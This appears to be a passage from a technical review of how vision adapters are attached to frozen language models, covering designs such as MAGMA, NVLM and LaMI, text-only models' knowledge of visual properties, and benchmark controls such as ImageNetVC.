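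Eichenberg, Black and colleagues (2021), in *MAGMA*, kept Frozen's idea of a visual prefix and added small trained layers inside the language model, GPT-J. They also trained the vision encoder, which came from CLIP. In the version they chose, the prefix has 144 vectors, and a small layer follows each attention block and each feed-forward block. It changes the vector h at every position to

A(h) = h + λ W₂ φ(W₁h)

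W₁ shrinks the vector from 4,096 numbers to 512. The function φ sets negative numbers to zero, W₂ expands the result back to 4,096, and λ is a scaling factor, here fixed at 1. Together, the two matrices have 2 × 4,096 × 512, or about 4.2 million, weights, a quarter as many as a full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. These layers process any vector they receive, whether it comes from an image or a word, while Flamingo's blocks have a separate image input.

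Eichenberg and colleagues trained the same system with and without these layers on about 3.8 million image-text pairs. With no worked examples, the layers made almost no difference on VQAv2 (36.6% with them, 36.4% without). With four examples, they raised accuracy from 41.8% to 45.2% on VQAv2 and from 16.5% to 22.5% on OK-VQA. The gain also depended on where the layers were placed. Averaged over four question-answering benchmarks, accuracy was 20.4% without the layers, 22.6% with them in both positions, and 20.0% and 20.4% in two versions that had them only after the feed-forward blocks.

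MAGMA's new layers also process words, so its text-only output differs from GPT-J's even though every original weight is unchanged. Removing the layers restores GPT-J exactly. The layers could in principle store new visual facts, but the model could have learned those facts from the words of the captions, as with the layers that Zhang and colleagues inserted.

*LLaMA-Adapter* (2023) describes a lighter design that adds the image features to learned prompt vectors at several layers, behind a gate that starts at zero. The first version trained 1.2 million weights, according to *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025). The second trained 14 million, with separate groups of weights for image-text and text-only instructions. This separation should limit interference between the two kinds of training, but the text-only output still differs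 from the original model's because the text-only group is trained to change it.

### Cross-attention at the scale of Llama 3

Meta's experimental vision models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* follow Flamingo's general approach, with a cross-attention layer after every fourth layer of the language model. In the 405-billion-parameter version, these layers add about 100 billion parameters, about a quarter of the language model's size.

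Meta trained the vision encoder instead of freezing it because this improved results, especially on reading text in images. Meta also found that encoders trained to match images with captions lose fine detail about location, so it took features from five intermediate layers as well as the last one, which gives 7,680 numbers per patch.

Cross-attention has a practical advantage for large images. In Meta's training data, an image had 2,308 vectors on average and its text only 192 tokens. A prefix design would pass all 2,308 vectors through every feed-forward layer of the language model. With cross-attention, text positions read from the image vectors at certain layers, and the image vectors skip the rest of the language model.

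Freezing the language model also let Meta develop the parts separately. After training the adapter with the base language model, Meta replaced that model's weights with those of the version trained to follow instructions, then continued training only the encoder and the adapter. Because the language model stayed frozen during this stage too, the output is exactly that of the text model when there is no image and the cross-attention layers are inactive.

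### Prefix or cross-attention: a comparison on the same data

Developers usually change the language model, encoder and data along with the adapter, which makes their designs hard to compare. Dai and colleagues, at the chip company NVIDIA, kept these largely constant and built three systems:

- NVLM-D uses a two-layer projector and puts all image vectors in the input sequence.
- NVLM-X uses gated cross-attention, without a resampler.
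- NVLM-H puts a small overview of the image in the input sequence and uses cross-attention for the detailed parts.

Each system divides a large image into up to six tiles and adds a smaller copy of the whole image. Every piece yields 256 vectors, so an image can have up to 1,792. In tests with a 34-billion-parameter language model, NVLM-X processed 50.6 training examples per second, NVLM-H 36.2 and NVLM-D 28.8.

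In experiments with the 34-billion-parameter model, NVLM-D was better at reading, scoring 87.4 on questions about documents against 80.9 for NVLM-X. NVLM-X led by 54.1 to 52.0 on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images. But NVLM-X trained on about 5.1 million examples (10,000 steps of 512), while NVLM-D trained on about 2.6 million (20,000 steps of 128). This difference makes NVLM-D's advantage in reading more convincing, and NVLM-X's lead on MMMU may come from the extra training.

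Dai and colleagues raised NVLM-D's document score from 80.2 to 87.4 by inserting a short text label before the vectors of each tile. The label identifies only which tile comes next. A frozen or lightly trained language model may thus fail to use visual information it has received because nothing indicates how the vectors are arranged.

### Should the language model stay frozen?

Alayrac and colleagues tested the decision directly on the smallest Flamingo, giving it four worked examples. The table shows accuracy in percent for the two question-answering benchmarks and CIDEr, a standard caption score, for the others.

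| Language model | OK-VQA | VQAv2 | Image captions | Video captions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 42.1 | 55.8 | 86.5 | 53.4 | 70.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 33.7 | 47.4 | 81.2 | 53.9 | 62.7 |
| Fine-tuned, with its original text data mixed in | 42.5 | 53.3 | 83.0 | 51.1 | 68.6 |
| Trained from scratch | 31.5 | 45.6 | 74.8 | 50.1 | 57.8 |

Fine-tuning reduced accuracy on OK-VQA by a fifth but did not harm video captions. This is consistent with the model forgetting things it had learned from text, and the third row supports that reading. When training also included the original text data, OK-VQA recovered completely and the overall score came within 2.1 points of the frozen model's. Most of the damage therefore came from the lack of text in the training data, rather than from changing the weights as such. Freezing was still slightly better and much faster, with a training step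 taking 1.74 seconds, compared with the equivalent of 5.34 seconds for fine-tuning with the added text.

Many later developers nevertheless follow the standard recipe and unfreeze the language model after a first stage of training. They keep it frozen at first because the projector's weights are still random, and training would otherwise change the language model's weights in response to meaningless vectors. The second stage uses questions, instructions and other specific tasks.

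Dai and colleagues give two reasons for the second step. A projector has too little capacity to do all the adapting, and the visual tasks come with instructions that were not in the language model's text training. They found that keeping the language model frozen during this step worked reasonably well for NVLM-X but reduced performance on visual tasks, so they unfroze it in all three systems.

NVLM's second training stage included a high-quality set of text-only examples to protect the language model's text abilities. On four text benchmarks that mostly test mathematics and coding, the 72-billion-parameter version of NVLM-D scored 4.3 points higher on average than the language model it started from. InternVL2, another open model that puts image vectors in the input sequence, lost 6.7 points. Unfreezing a language model can evidently improve or harm its text abilities, depending on the training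 data.

Dai and colleagues credit the 4.3-point gain to the quality of the text examples and to the many mathematical problems in the visual training data, so it should not count as evidence that pictures improve a model's knowledge. Isolating the effect of the pictures would require training the same language model on the same text without them.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Alayrac and colleagues trained on web data and tested how well the system learned a task from a few examples, an ability that comes largely from text training. Dai and colleagues trained on curated tasks and tested skills such as reading charts and documents, where the language model has more to learn. They also included text in the training data from the start of the unfrozen stage, the remedy that had removed most of the damage in Flamingo.

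A frozen language model can also be competitive if its adapter is large enough. In the comparison by Dai and colleagues, the Llama 3 vision model with 70 billion parameters scored close to NVLM-D on MMMU (60.6 against 59.7) and document questions (92.2 against 92.6), but was further behind on VQAv2 (79.1 against 85.4). The two systems differ in their language models and training data, so these scores don't establish which method is better. The Llama 3 adapter had many billions of weights and was trained on about six billion image-text pairs.

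Some recent designs compromise between freezing the language model and training all of it. Cui and colleagues argue that a fully frozen language model may fail to pick up the additional detail that their encoder provides. They therefore replace some weight matrices W in its first four layers with W + BA, where B and A are thin trainable matrices with few weights. They do this only for the matrices that compute queries and keys, so training changes where each position attends but not how these layers transform the content it collects. With LLaVA-1.5, the complete system scored 68.5 on questions about text in photographs, against 64.3 for ordinary fine-tuning in the same settings. The complete system also changes the encoder, so this comparison doesn't show how much the language model's new matrices contributed.

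Those matrices also affect attention between words, so text-only answers can change unless one removes the matrices. CogVLM avoids this by using its added weights only for image positions, and the GLM-5.2 adapter of 2026 avoids it by adding nothing to the language model.

The following table compares the main designs in this section. "Same" means that, without an image, the model produces exactly the same output as the original language model.

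| Design | What developers train | Where the image enters | Image vectors | Text-only output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Query module and linear map | Input sequence | 32 | Same |
| Flamingo | Resampler and gated cross-attention blocks | Between frozen layers | 64 | Same if the gates are closed |
| MAGMA | Vision encoder, linear map and small layers in the language model | Input sequence | 144 | Changed; same if one removes the small layers |
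| Llama 3 vision models | Vision encoder and cross-attention layers | After every fourth layer | 2,308 on average in training | Same if the new layers are inactive |
| NVLM-D | Projector, then also the language model | Input sequence | Up to 1,792 | Changed |
| NVLM-X | Cross-attention layers, then also the language model | Between layers | Up to 1,792 | Changed |
| NVLM-H | Projector and cross-attention layers, then also the language model | Input sequence and between layers | 256 in the input, up to 1,536 between layers | Changed |

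## What models trained only on text know about how things look

A frozen language model has already learned a good deal about how things look from text alone. An adapter should be credited only with what it adds to this baseline, which is higher than early studies suggested.

### Reporting bias and the colour of bananas

Writers tend to mention a banana's colour when it is unusual. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) found that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in the Google Books corpus. Researchers use the term "reporting bias" for this tendency to mention the unusual and leave out the obvious. A model that reproduced such counts would predict that most bananas are green.

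To measure the effect, Paik and colleagues asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. They then counted how often a colour word came before the object's name in the books. Colour words came before 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, compared with 20.3% for objects that come in any colour, such as shirts.

Paik and colleagues also had text-only models complete sentences like "Most bananas are ...". The best of these models, RoBERTa, gave the right colour for 42.9% of the single-colour objects. Choosing the colour word that most often precedes the object in Google Books gives the right colour for 43.9%. The models' rankings of colours agreed better with the word counts (an average correlation of 0.63) than with the human ratings (0.40). They concluded that reporting bias inherently limits training on text alone.

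The largest of those models had only 1.5 billion parameters. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test with much larger models. The table shows their results for GPT-3 on the single-colour objects, with five worked examples in the prompt. The model sizes are third-party estimates.

| Source of the answer | Accuracy (%) | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with word counts |
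|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books word counts | 43.9 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 19.7 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 32.3 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 53.5 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 82.3 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

As GPT-3 grows, its answers at first move closer to both the word counts and the human ratings. The largest model's answers agree better with the ratings than with the counts. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, reached 80.8%. Liu and colleagues discuss ten of PaLM's errors and consider only one, calling picnic baskets red, a clear mistake.

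So reporting bias distorts the counts of neighbouring words, but it doesn't remove the information from text. A passage about ripening can reveal the usual colour of bananas without containing the phrase "yellow banana". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that large models may memorise longer passages of this kind, or may have learned that "most" in the question calls for the typical colour. Either way, the model gives the right answer without having seen an image. However, colour may be an unusually easy case, and these results don't show that knowledge of shape, material or size improves as much with scale. Earlier tests of a wider range of properties with ViComTe, another visual commonsense benchmark, found that among small models, the larger ones did no better.

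### Colour words and perceived colour

A model could learn that carrots are orange without learning that orange is more like red than like blue. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) tested whether text-only models learn such relations between colours. It used CIELAB as its reference, a space that describes each colour by three numbers: its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. Distances in CIELAB correspond to the differences people perceive.

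The researchers took data from a study in which 51 people named each of 330 colour samples. They located each colour word at the average position of the samples people had given that name, and kept the 18 commonest words. For two words at a distance d, they defined the perceptual similarity as

s = exp(−0.001 d²)

The similarity between two colours falls from 0.90 at a distance of 10 to 0.08 at a distance of 50, so beyond a certain distance they simply count as different.

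To represent each color word, they put it into 366 template sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the model's internal vectors for it. They checked whether pairs of words with similar vectors were also similar in CIELAB, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.24 in the best layer of BERT's large version. In four smaller versions, it was 0.08, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.16 in order of size, and only the last differed significantly from zero.

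These are weak correlations, and fastText, a much simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector, reached 0.23. Abdou and colleagues got higher scores with a second test, in which they trained a linear map to predict the CIELAB position of a colour sample from the vectors of the words people used for it. After subtracting the score for randomly reassigned colours, the map explained up to 76% of the variance with BERT and 70 to 72% with fastText or plain co-occurrence statistics. The simplest statistics of which words occur together therefore contain most of the colour structure that a linear map can recover.

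Warm colours matched CIELAB better than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues suggest this is because the objects people talk about are more often warm-coloured, while blues and greens tend to be in the background. Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, like "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched less well, presumably because such phrases contain little information about actual colours. In a preliminary test, two models trained on images as well as text gave about the same results as the text-only ones.

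### Which texts prepare a model for pictures

*Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) examines how text-only training affects a model's later performance with pictures, which neither of the previous two studies shows. The team, working at Meta, trained language models from scratch on different texts and then gave them all the same visual training. They ran more than 100 experiments, which took 500,000 hours of processor time. Most used models with 3 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens of text.

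The visual training had the standard two stages. The first trained only the projector, on one million captioned images, and the second fine-tuned the system on 3.5 million instructions, about two million of them with images. The results therefore show how well a text prepares a model for visual training, which differs somewhat from what a permanently frozen model can do.

Han and colleagues tested each system on 16 benchmarks in four groups. "General" tests require identifying what is in a picture, and "text and charts" tests require reading. "Knowledge" tests include science and mathematics problems with images, and "vision-centric" tests cover counting, spatial relations and visual puzzles.

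One experiment compared 16 models, each trained on a single source of text. Models trained on code, mathematics, academic writing, or texts about art or food were among the best at vision-centric tasks. Models trained on ordinary web pages did best on general and reading tasks. Another experiment varied the share of particular kinds of text from 0 to 100%. Adding more reasoning text (code, mathematics and science) helped until its share reached about 75%. Text describing how things look helped at first, but the benefit soon levelled off.

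From these results, Han and colleagues conclude that text gives a model two largely separate "priors", or latent abilities. A reasoning prior comes from reasoning text and transfers to visual problems, while a perception prior comes from broad and varied text. Two other findings support this distinction. Reasoning text helped reasoning-heavy tasks by a similar amount with three different vision encoders, whereas perception results depended on the encoder. Across 105 models, scores on general and reading tasks tended to rise together (a correlation of 0.37), as did scores on knowledge and vision-centric tasks (0.33), with little or no correlation between the two pairs. These correlations are modest, so they suggest a separation but don't establish it.

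Changing the mixture of reasoning and descriptive text had a small effect on overall accuracy. The best mixture tested, with about 60% reasoning text and 15% descriptive text, scored 32.7% on average, and the worst scored 30.7%. All experiments used the same random seed, so there is no estimate of how much these scores vary by chance.

Han and colleagues then trained two models with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. One used the mixture that had worked best for language tasks, and the other used a "balanced" mixture with more code and mathematics. They also tried adding a "blind" stage, which trained the model on the visual questions without the images before the normal training. The table gives accuracy in percent.

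| Model | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centric | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language mixture | 46.92 | 28.35 | 21.49 | 46.31 | 37.32 |
| Language mixture, blind stage added | 48.16 | 30.30 | 20.77 | 47.01 | 38.20 |
| Balanced mixture | 49.59 | 29.02 | 23.63 | 46.59 | 38.64 |
| Balanced mixture, blind stage added | 50.90 | 31.25 | 22.60 | 47.32 | 39.56 |

The balanced mixture raised the overall score by 1.3 points, with the largest gains on general tasks and on text and charts, the two groups that Han and colleagues associate with perception. Knowledge and vision-centric tasks, which should benefit most from a reasoning prior, improved by only 0.7 and 0.3 points. This doesn't fit their account well, although the two mixtures also differed in other ways, such as the amount of literature.

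The blind stage added another 0.9 points, even though training without images can't teach a model to see. Some of the apparent visual benefit of better training text may likewise come from the model getting better at answering questions without using the image.

### Joining two frozen networks

Ruthardt, Burghouts and colleagues (2026), in *Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment*, kept the language model frozen throughout, so their results depend more directly on what it learned from text. They trained a linear map P from the language model's vectors to those of DINOv2, a vision encoder that had learned from images without captions. To classify an image x, the system picks the class c whose mapped description is closest in direction to the image's vector:

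ĉ = argmax over c of cos(v(x), P(h(c)))

Here v is the vision encoder and h is the language model. None of the test classes appeared in the map's training data. If the map was trained on horses and tigers but not zebras, it can recognise a zebra only if the language model's vector for "zebra" is suitably related to its vectors for the other animals.

When the researchers replaced the language model's vectors with arbitrary codes for each class, accuracy was 4.5%, close to random guessing. Accuracy with class names alone was 14.2% for BERT, 39.8% for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 42.8% for Gemma 2 with 9 billion. Across models, accuracy correlated at 0.77 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU text exam. Text-only training therefore produces relations between concepts that carry over to images, and these relations tend to be more useful in better language models.

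Ruthardt and colleagues then built a general image classifier, ShareLock, with a four-layer network in place of the linear map. Trained to match images with captions on 563,000 pairs, it classified 51.5% of images correctly on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. CLIP reached 16.0% when trained from scratch on 2.8 million pairs, and 68.4% with 400 million. ShareLock took about ten hours to train on one graphics processor, including nine hours to compute the frozen networks' features.

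Much of ShareLock's accuracy comes from the vision encoder, which had already learned to distinguish many kinds of object. Trained on 2.8 million pairs, ShareLock scored 54.5% with Llama 3 and 44.3% with a small frozen BERT model, so the better language model accounts for about ten points. A test in Chinese shows the language model's contribution more clearly. A ShareLock model trained on 8.5 million pairs with mostly English captions scored 38.7% with Chinese class names, compared with 1.4% for the original CLIP. The language model must have connected the Chinese words to the English ones.

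ShareLock was poor at fine distinctions. The version trained on 563,000 pairs identified 5.1% of car models and 6.5% of aircraft types. Even with 8.5 million pairs, it did no better than chance on Winoground, which tests whether a system can match two images with two captions that contain the same words in a different order.

The direction of the map also mattered. ShareLock maps text into the image space, the reverse of what a projector does. When Ruthardt and colleagues reversed the direction, accuracy fell from 54.5% to 22.4%. They suggest that language vectors contain information, such as syntax, that can't be predicted from an image. A projector trained on captions may avoid this problem because it doesn't have to reproduce a particular text vector. Adding trained layers on both the image and text sides also reduced ShareLock's accuracy, but *Assessing and Learning Alignment of Unimodal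 Vision and Language Models* (2024) reports better results than ShareLock's using the same two frozen networks with trained layers on both sides. The best way to connect two such networks evidently depends on the training method.

### Are vision and language models converging?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers a general explanation for such results. It proposes that as neural networks improve, their internal representations converge towards the same statistical model of reality, whether they learn from images or text.

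Their theoretical argument concerns an idealised world in which images and text are both complete records of the same events. Certain training methods make the similarity of two items a and b equal, up to a constant, to

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

This quantity measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If red and orange occur together equally often in pictures and in text, both kinds of model should place them equally close. Huh and colleagues found that co-occurrence in photographs and in text gives roughly the same arrangement of colours, which also resembles CIELAB. Real captions are far from complete, though, and Huh and colleagues accept that models can't converge on information that only one of them receives.

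To measure convergence, they took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair i, they found the ten images closest to the image according to a vision model, and the ten captions closest to the caption according to a language model. The score is the share of neighbours the two lists have in common:

sᵢ = |Nᵢ(images) ∩ Nᵢ(captions)| / 10

Better language models had higher average scores, but the highest was only 0.16, compared with 0.01 for random lists. Huh and colleagues leave open whether a score of 0.16 indicates strong or weak alignment.

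Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that small collections exaggerate the agreement between vision and language models. If a collection of 1,024 images contains only two cars, both models will choose one as the nearest neighbour of the other. With millions of images, the vision model might choose a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections, so the measure itself still works at that scale. Agreement between vision and language remained stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. The two kinds of model seem to agree on broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

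Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the trend towards higher scores. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to the short, noisy Wikipedia captions. The correlation between alignment and MMLU scores was 0.66 with detailed captions written by people, compared with 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions. But they too used samples of 1,024 pairs, so their result doesn't answer the objection about fine detail.

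In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) give more direct evidence of shared structure. For each word, they calculated the direction in a model's internal space that most increases its tendency to produce that word. Using 1,446 words, they fitted a rotation from these directions in a text-only Llama model to those in the image vectors of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. They then rotated the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" directions, which they had not used for fitting, and added it to the image vectors of a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL then answered "elephant". Similar rotations worked with image classifiers that had never been trained on text, so the match doesn't depend on captioned images. These tests again concern kinds of object, where Koepke and colleagues also find agreement.

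### What a small adapter can build on

This shared structure helps explain how an adapter with only a few million weights can work. A language model already distinguishes penguins from puffins, so the adapter doesn't have to supply that distinction, and an adapter that works for many birds may also work for one that was missing from its training captions. The shared structure probably helps less with details such as a bird's pose or the exact shape of its beak, since vision and language models arrange these differently.

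However, high alignment scores don't guarantee correct answers, because they compare internal vectors rather than outputs. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models can have similar representations and still reason differently. On that paper's similarity measure, untrained models scored higher than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), so some of the similarity can come from the architecture alone.

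RoBERTa illustrates the gap between the structure of a model's representations and the answers it gives. In one test by Abdou and colleagues, which presented colour words on their own, its best layer had a correlation of 0.33 with CIELAB, the highest they report for any of the models. But when Liu and colleagues asked it for the colour of most bananas, its first choice was "green".

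## Visual-property questions answered with and without a relevant picture

Training an adapter on a frozen language model doesn't change the model's answers to text-only prompts, so any improvement on questions about how things look must come from the picture. The improvement depends heavily on the property. In the most direct early test, pictures helped a good deal on questions about colour and material but made almost no difference on questions about shape.

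### How ImageNetVC works

Xia and colleagues built the ImageNetVC benchmark to compare language models with and without pictures. It has 4,076 human-written questions about the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Three examiners then went through each category and kept only the questions that all of them approved. In a further round, three examiners judged each question on its own and sorted it into one of five groups:

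- Colour has 557 questions and 11 possible answers.
- Shape has 424 questions and 12 possible answers, such as round, oval, triangle and cylinder.
- Material has 430 questions and 16 possible answers.
- Component has 1,114 yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the koala have a tail?"
- The remaining 1,551 questions are about such things as relative length and size, where an animal lives, and how many of something it has.

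Some questions are about a whole object and others are about part of one, such as a tiger shark's dorsal fin. People answered 93.5% of the questions correctly on average, ranging from 90.5% for material to 98.9% for component, so most of the questions have an answer that people agree on.

To test a model, Xia and colleagues put the question into a prompt that ends in words like "The answer is". They then looked up the probability p(y) that the model gives to each possible answer y, and converted these probabilities into shares that add up to 1:

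s(y) = 1 / (−log p(y)), q(y) = exp(s(y)) / Σ exp(s(y′))

If the model gives "white" a probability of 0.5 and "grey" 0.1, their scores s are 1.44 and 0.43. If these were the only two candidates, their shares would be 0.73 and 0.27. Xia and colleagues also corrected for answers that the prompt's wording favours regardless of the question, and averaged accuracy over five wordings.

For the tests with pictures, they collected 100 images per question from Google Image Search and 100 from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. CLIP ranked all 200 by their similarity to the question, and the ten best matches went to the model one at a time. The final share of an answer is the average over the ten pictures v₁ to v₁₀:

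q(y | v₁, …, v₁₀) = (1/10) Σᵢ q(y | vᵢ)

Suppose seven pictures of a Samoyed each give "white" a share of 0.8, and three taken at sunset each give it 0.3. The average is 0.65, so "white" is still the top answer. Averaging reduces the influence of unusual pictures, although the model never compares one picture with another. Accuracy rose as the number of pictures increased from one to ten and changed little after that.

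### What a relevant picture adds

The main control uses BLIP-2, the query-module design, attached to the frozen language model OPT with 2.7 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last row shows OPT alone, given five other questions with their answers beforehand. That row's average is the mean of the five scores.

| Input | Colour | Shape | Material | Component | Other | Average |
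|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT alone | 25.8 | 39.9 | 40.2 | 51.3 | 48.1 | 41.1 |
| BLIP-2, no picture | 26.4 | 41.1 | 40.5 | 50.9 | 48.8 | 41.5 |
| BLIP-2, random pictures | 20.1 | 38.9 | 42.0 | 51.9 | 47.4 | 40.9 |
| BLIP-2, pictures from a web search | 44.2 | 40.5 | 60.2 | 52.9 | 51.0 | 49.8 |
| BLIP-2, generated pictures | 43.2 | 39.5 | 59.2 | 53.8 | 51.3 | 49.4 |
| BLIP-2, best-matched pictures | 44.7 | 40.3 | 61.9 | 54.0 | 51.7 | 50.5 |
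| OPT alone, five text examples | 33.4 | 49.7 | 58.7 | 54.5 | 55.6 | 50.4 |

Without a picture, BLIP-2 should give exactly the same answers as OPT. The small differences between the top two rows presumably come from the software or the prompt, and roughly show how much such details can change scores. The two rows differ by 1.2 points on shape. The best-matched pictures changed OPT's score on shape by only 0.4 points, or about two questions, which is too little to be meaningful.

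Random pictures did not help on average, so the benefit of relevant pictures does not come merely from having image vectors in front of the question. (Xia and colleagues report an average of 40.9 for random pictures, but the five scores in that row average 40.1. The conclusion is the same with either figure.) Random pictures lowered accuracy on colour by about six points, which suggests that BLIP-2 reads colours from whatever picture it receives, even one of the wrong object.

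Five text examples raised OPT's average by as much as the best pictures did, though the gains were distributed differently. On material, the examples brought OPT to 58.7%, close to the 61.9% with pictures. Much of the information about materials must already have been in OPT's weights, but OPT did not use it when given the plain question. The pictures did far better than the examples only on colour.

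Pictures raised scores on component questions by less than three points, and a score of 54.0% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. It may be hard to tell from a photograph that a koala has no tail, because the tail could be out of view. Text is a better source for such facts. LLaMA, a text-only model with 65 billion parameters, reached 84.0% on these questions with five examples.

Other adapters show the same pattern. BLIP-2 raised the accuracy of the 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT by 16.8 points on colour and 15.2 on material, but only 0.5 on shape. MAGMA raised GPT-J's accuracy by 15.0, 11.7 and 0.5 points respectively. MAGMA's extra layers also process words, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pictures. Xia and colleagues report a no-picture control only for BLIP-2.

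### Why shape did not improve

The pictures are probably not the problem. Xia and colleagues also tested BLIP, an earlier system that its developers had fine-tuned on VQAv2 questions. With the same kind of pictures, BLIP answered 70.0% of the shape questions correctly, which suggests that the pictures show the shapes. This isn't conclusive, because BLIP wrote its answers freely instead of choosing from a list, and nobody tested how well it could guess without the pictures.

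A plausible explanation is that captions seldom mention shape. A caption writer might write "a red ball" but has little reason to write "a round ball". Training on captions would then do little to train an adapter to convey shape in a form that makes the language model produce the right word. Xia and colleagues did not test this explanation or whether the problem lies in the vision encoders, although BLIP-2 and MAGMA both use encoders trained to match images with captions.

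Questions about parts may also be difficult. When asked the shape of a jack-o'-lantern's eyes, BLIP-2 answered "square", while ChatGPT correctly answered "triangle" without a picture. But some colour questions are also about parts, and pictures sometimes help with those. BLIP-2 correctly answered that a goldfinch's tail is black, while ChatGPT answered "yellow", the colour people associate with the bird. Difficulty with parts therefore can't fully explain the difference between shape and colour questions, unless shape questions concern parts much more often.

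Another untested possibility is that shape words describe solid objects, whereas a photograph shows an outline from one side. A tin can is a cylinder, but its outline may be a rectangle, which is also on the list of answers. Naming a colour doesn't require working out a solid shape from an outline.

The wording of the task explains part of the low score, since five text examples raised OPT's accuracy on shape by almost ten points without any picture. Examples also seem to help an adapter use pictures. MAGMA with examples did better in all five groups than both MAGMA without examples and GPT-J with examples.

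### Finding pictures for a text question

The researchers chose the pictures in these experiments, but other systems find them automatically, so a user can ask a question in text alone. An early example is VaLM, from *Visually-Augmented Language Modeling* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2022). At each token, VaLM uses CLIP to retrieve the four or eight images closest to the preceding text from a collection of 200 million. In the model's second-to-last layer, the text can attend to these images as well as to the earlier words.

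VaLM's developers trained all 124 million parameters from scratch instead of freezing the language model, with retrieved pictures present throughout. They also trained a comparison model of the same size on the same text without pictures. The controls are useful here because the developers switched off retrieval after training. Memory Color and Color Terms ask for the typical colours of objects, and Relative Size asks which of two objects is larger.

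| Model (accuracy in percent) | Memory Color | Color Terms | Relative Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only comparison model | 44.1 | 39.1 | 47.2 |
| VaLM, four retrieved pictures | 54.0 | 52.7 | 85.0 |
| VaLM, random pictures | 41.5 | 38.5 | 49.6 |
| VaLM, no pictures | 43.1 | 40.5 | 59.4 |

Without relevant pictures, VaLM was no better at colours than the comparison model. Training on web text with matching pictures at every token had apparently added no extra knowledge of colour to its weights. Part of the drop in colour accuracy may be due to disruption, since VaLM had never worked without pictures and also became worse at predicting text in general when they were missing. On size, VaLM still led by 12 points without pictures, but the size results are erratic. Retrieving eight pictures instead of four lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 62.4%.

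Yang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Z-LaVI*, left the language model unchanged and combined its answers with those of CLIP. Their system collects pictures by web search and image generation, and CLIP measures how well each candidate answer fits them. The final probability is a weighted average:

p(y) = (1 − w) · p_LM(y) + w · p_CLIP(y), where w = 1 / (1 + exp(−n_CLIP / n_LM))

Here n_CLIP and n_LM are the numbers of parameters in the two models. The idea is to rely less on CLIP when the language model is large. However, the ratio is always positive, so CLIP's weight, w, is always greater than 0.5, however good the language model is. With CLIP's 150 million parameters, w is 0.514 for a language model with 2.7 billion parameters and 0.501 for one with 30 billion.

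Z-LaVI's results on shape conflict. On ViComTe, it raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter OPT from 60.0% to 72.1%. On ImageNetVC, Xia and colleagues found that it lowered shape accuracy by 5.4 to 8.7 points with three smaller language models, while raising colour accuracy by 7.7 to 11.5 points. The two benchmarks use different kinds of questions. ViComTe's shape test covers only 140 objects and concerns the overall shape of each, such as the oval shape of an egg. Its scores also depend strongly on wording. A small language model scored 2% with the template "X is of shape Y" and 61% with "The shape of the X is Y". A gain on such a benchmark may partly reflect CLIP correcting for an awkward template.

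Yang and colleagues also tested whether any second model would help as much as CLIP and its pictures. They substituted a text-only model trained by a similar method, and the pictures gave larger gains on all six datasets in this test, which covered science questions, ambiguous words and the topics of texts. Yet CLIP's text encoder did fairly well without pictures. On SciQ, a set of science questions where guessing gives 25.0%, CLIP scored 41.1% from text alone and 49.5% with pictures.

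### LaMI: adding the picture after the text

*Improving Visual Commonsense in Language Models via Multiple Image Generation* (Yariv, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) presents a more elaborate system, LaMI, which generates its own images and adds them to the language model only at the last stage.

A frozen image generator produces several pictures from the user's text, usually six, and a frozen CLIP encoder turns each into vectors. A projector with two layers then gives these vectors the same width as the language model's own. Meanwhile, the frozen language model processes the text as usual. Only after its last layer do the two meet, in a new attention layer:

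Q = text vectors, K = V = [picture vectors ; text vectors]

Q, K and V first pass through learned matrices, as in ordinary attention. Each text position can then collect information from the picture and the earlier text, and a trained linear map converts the result into a score for every word in the vocabulary. This is late fusion, whereas in a prefix design the picture passes through all the frozen layers and can change how they process the words. With late fusion, an irrelevant picture can't affect how the frozen layers process the question, but those layers also can't help interpret the picture.

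Yariv and colleagues trained only the projector and the fusion layer. They mainly used 5.4 million descriptions of image regions and 220,000 captioned images, and added some Wikipedia text with generated pictures to get the system used to generated pictures. Training took 50 GPU hours with GPT-2 and 192 with Llama 3.

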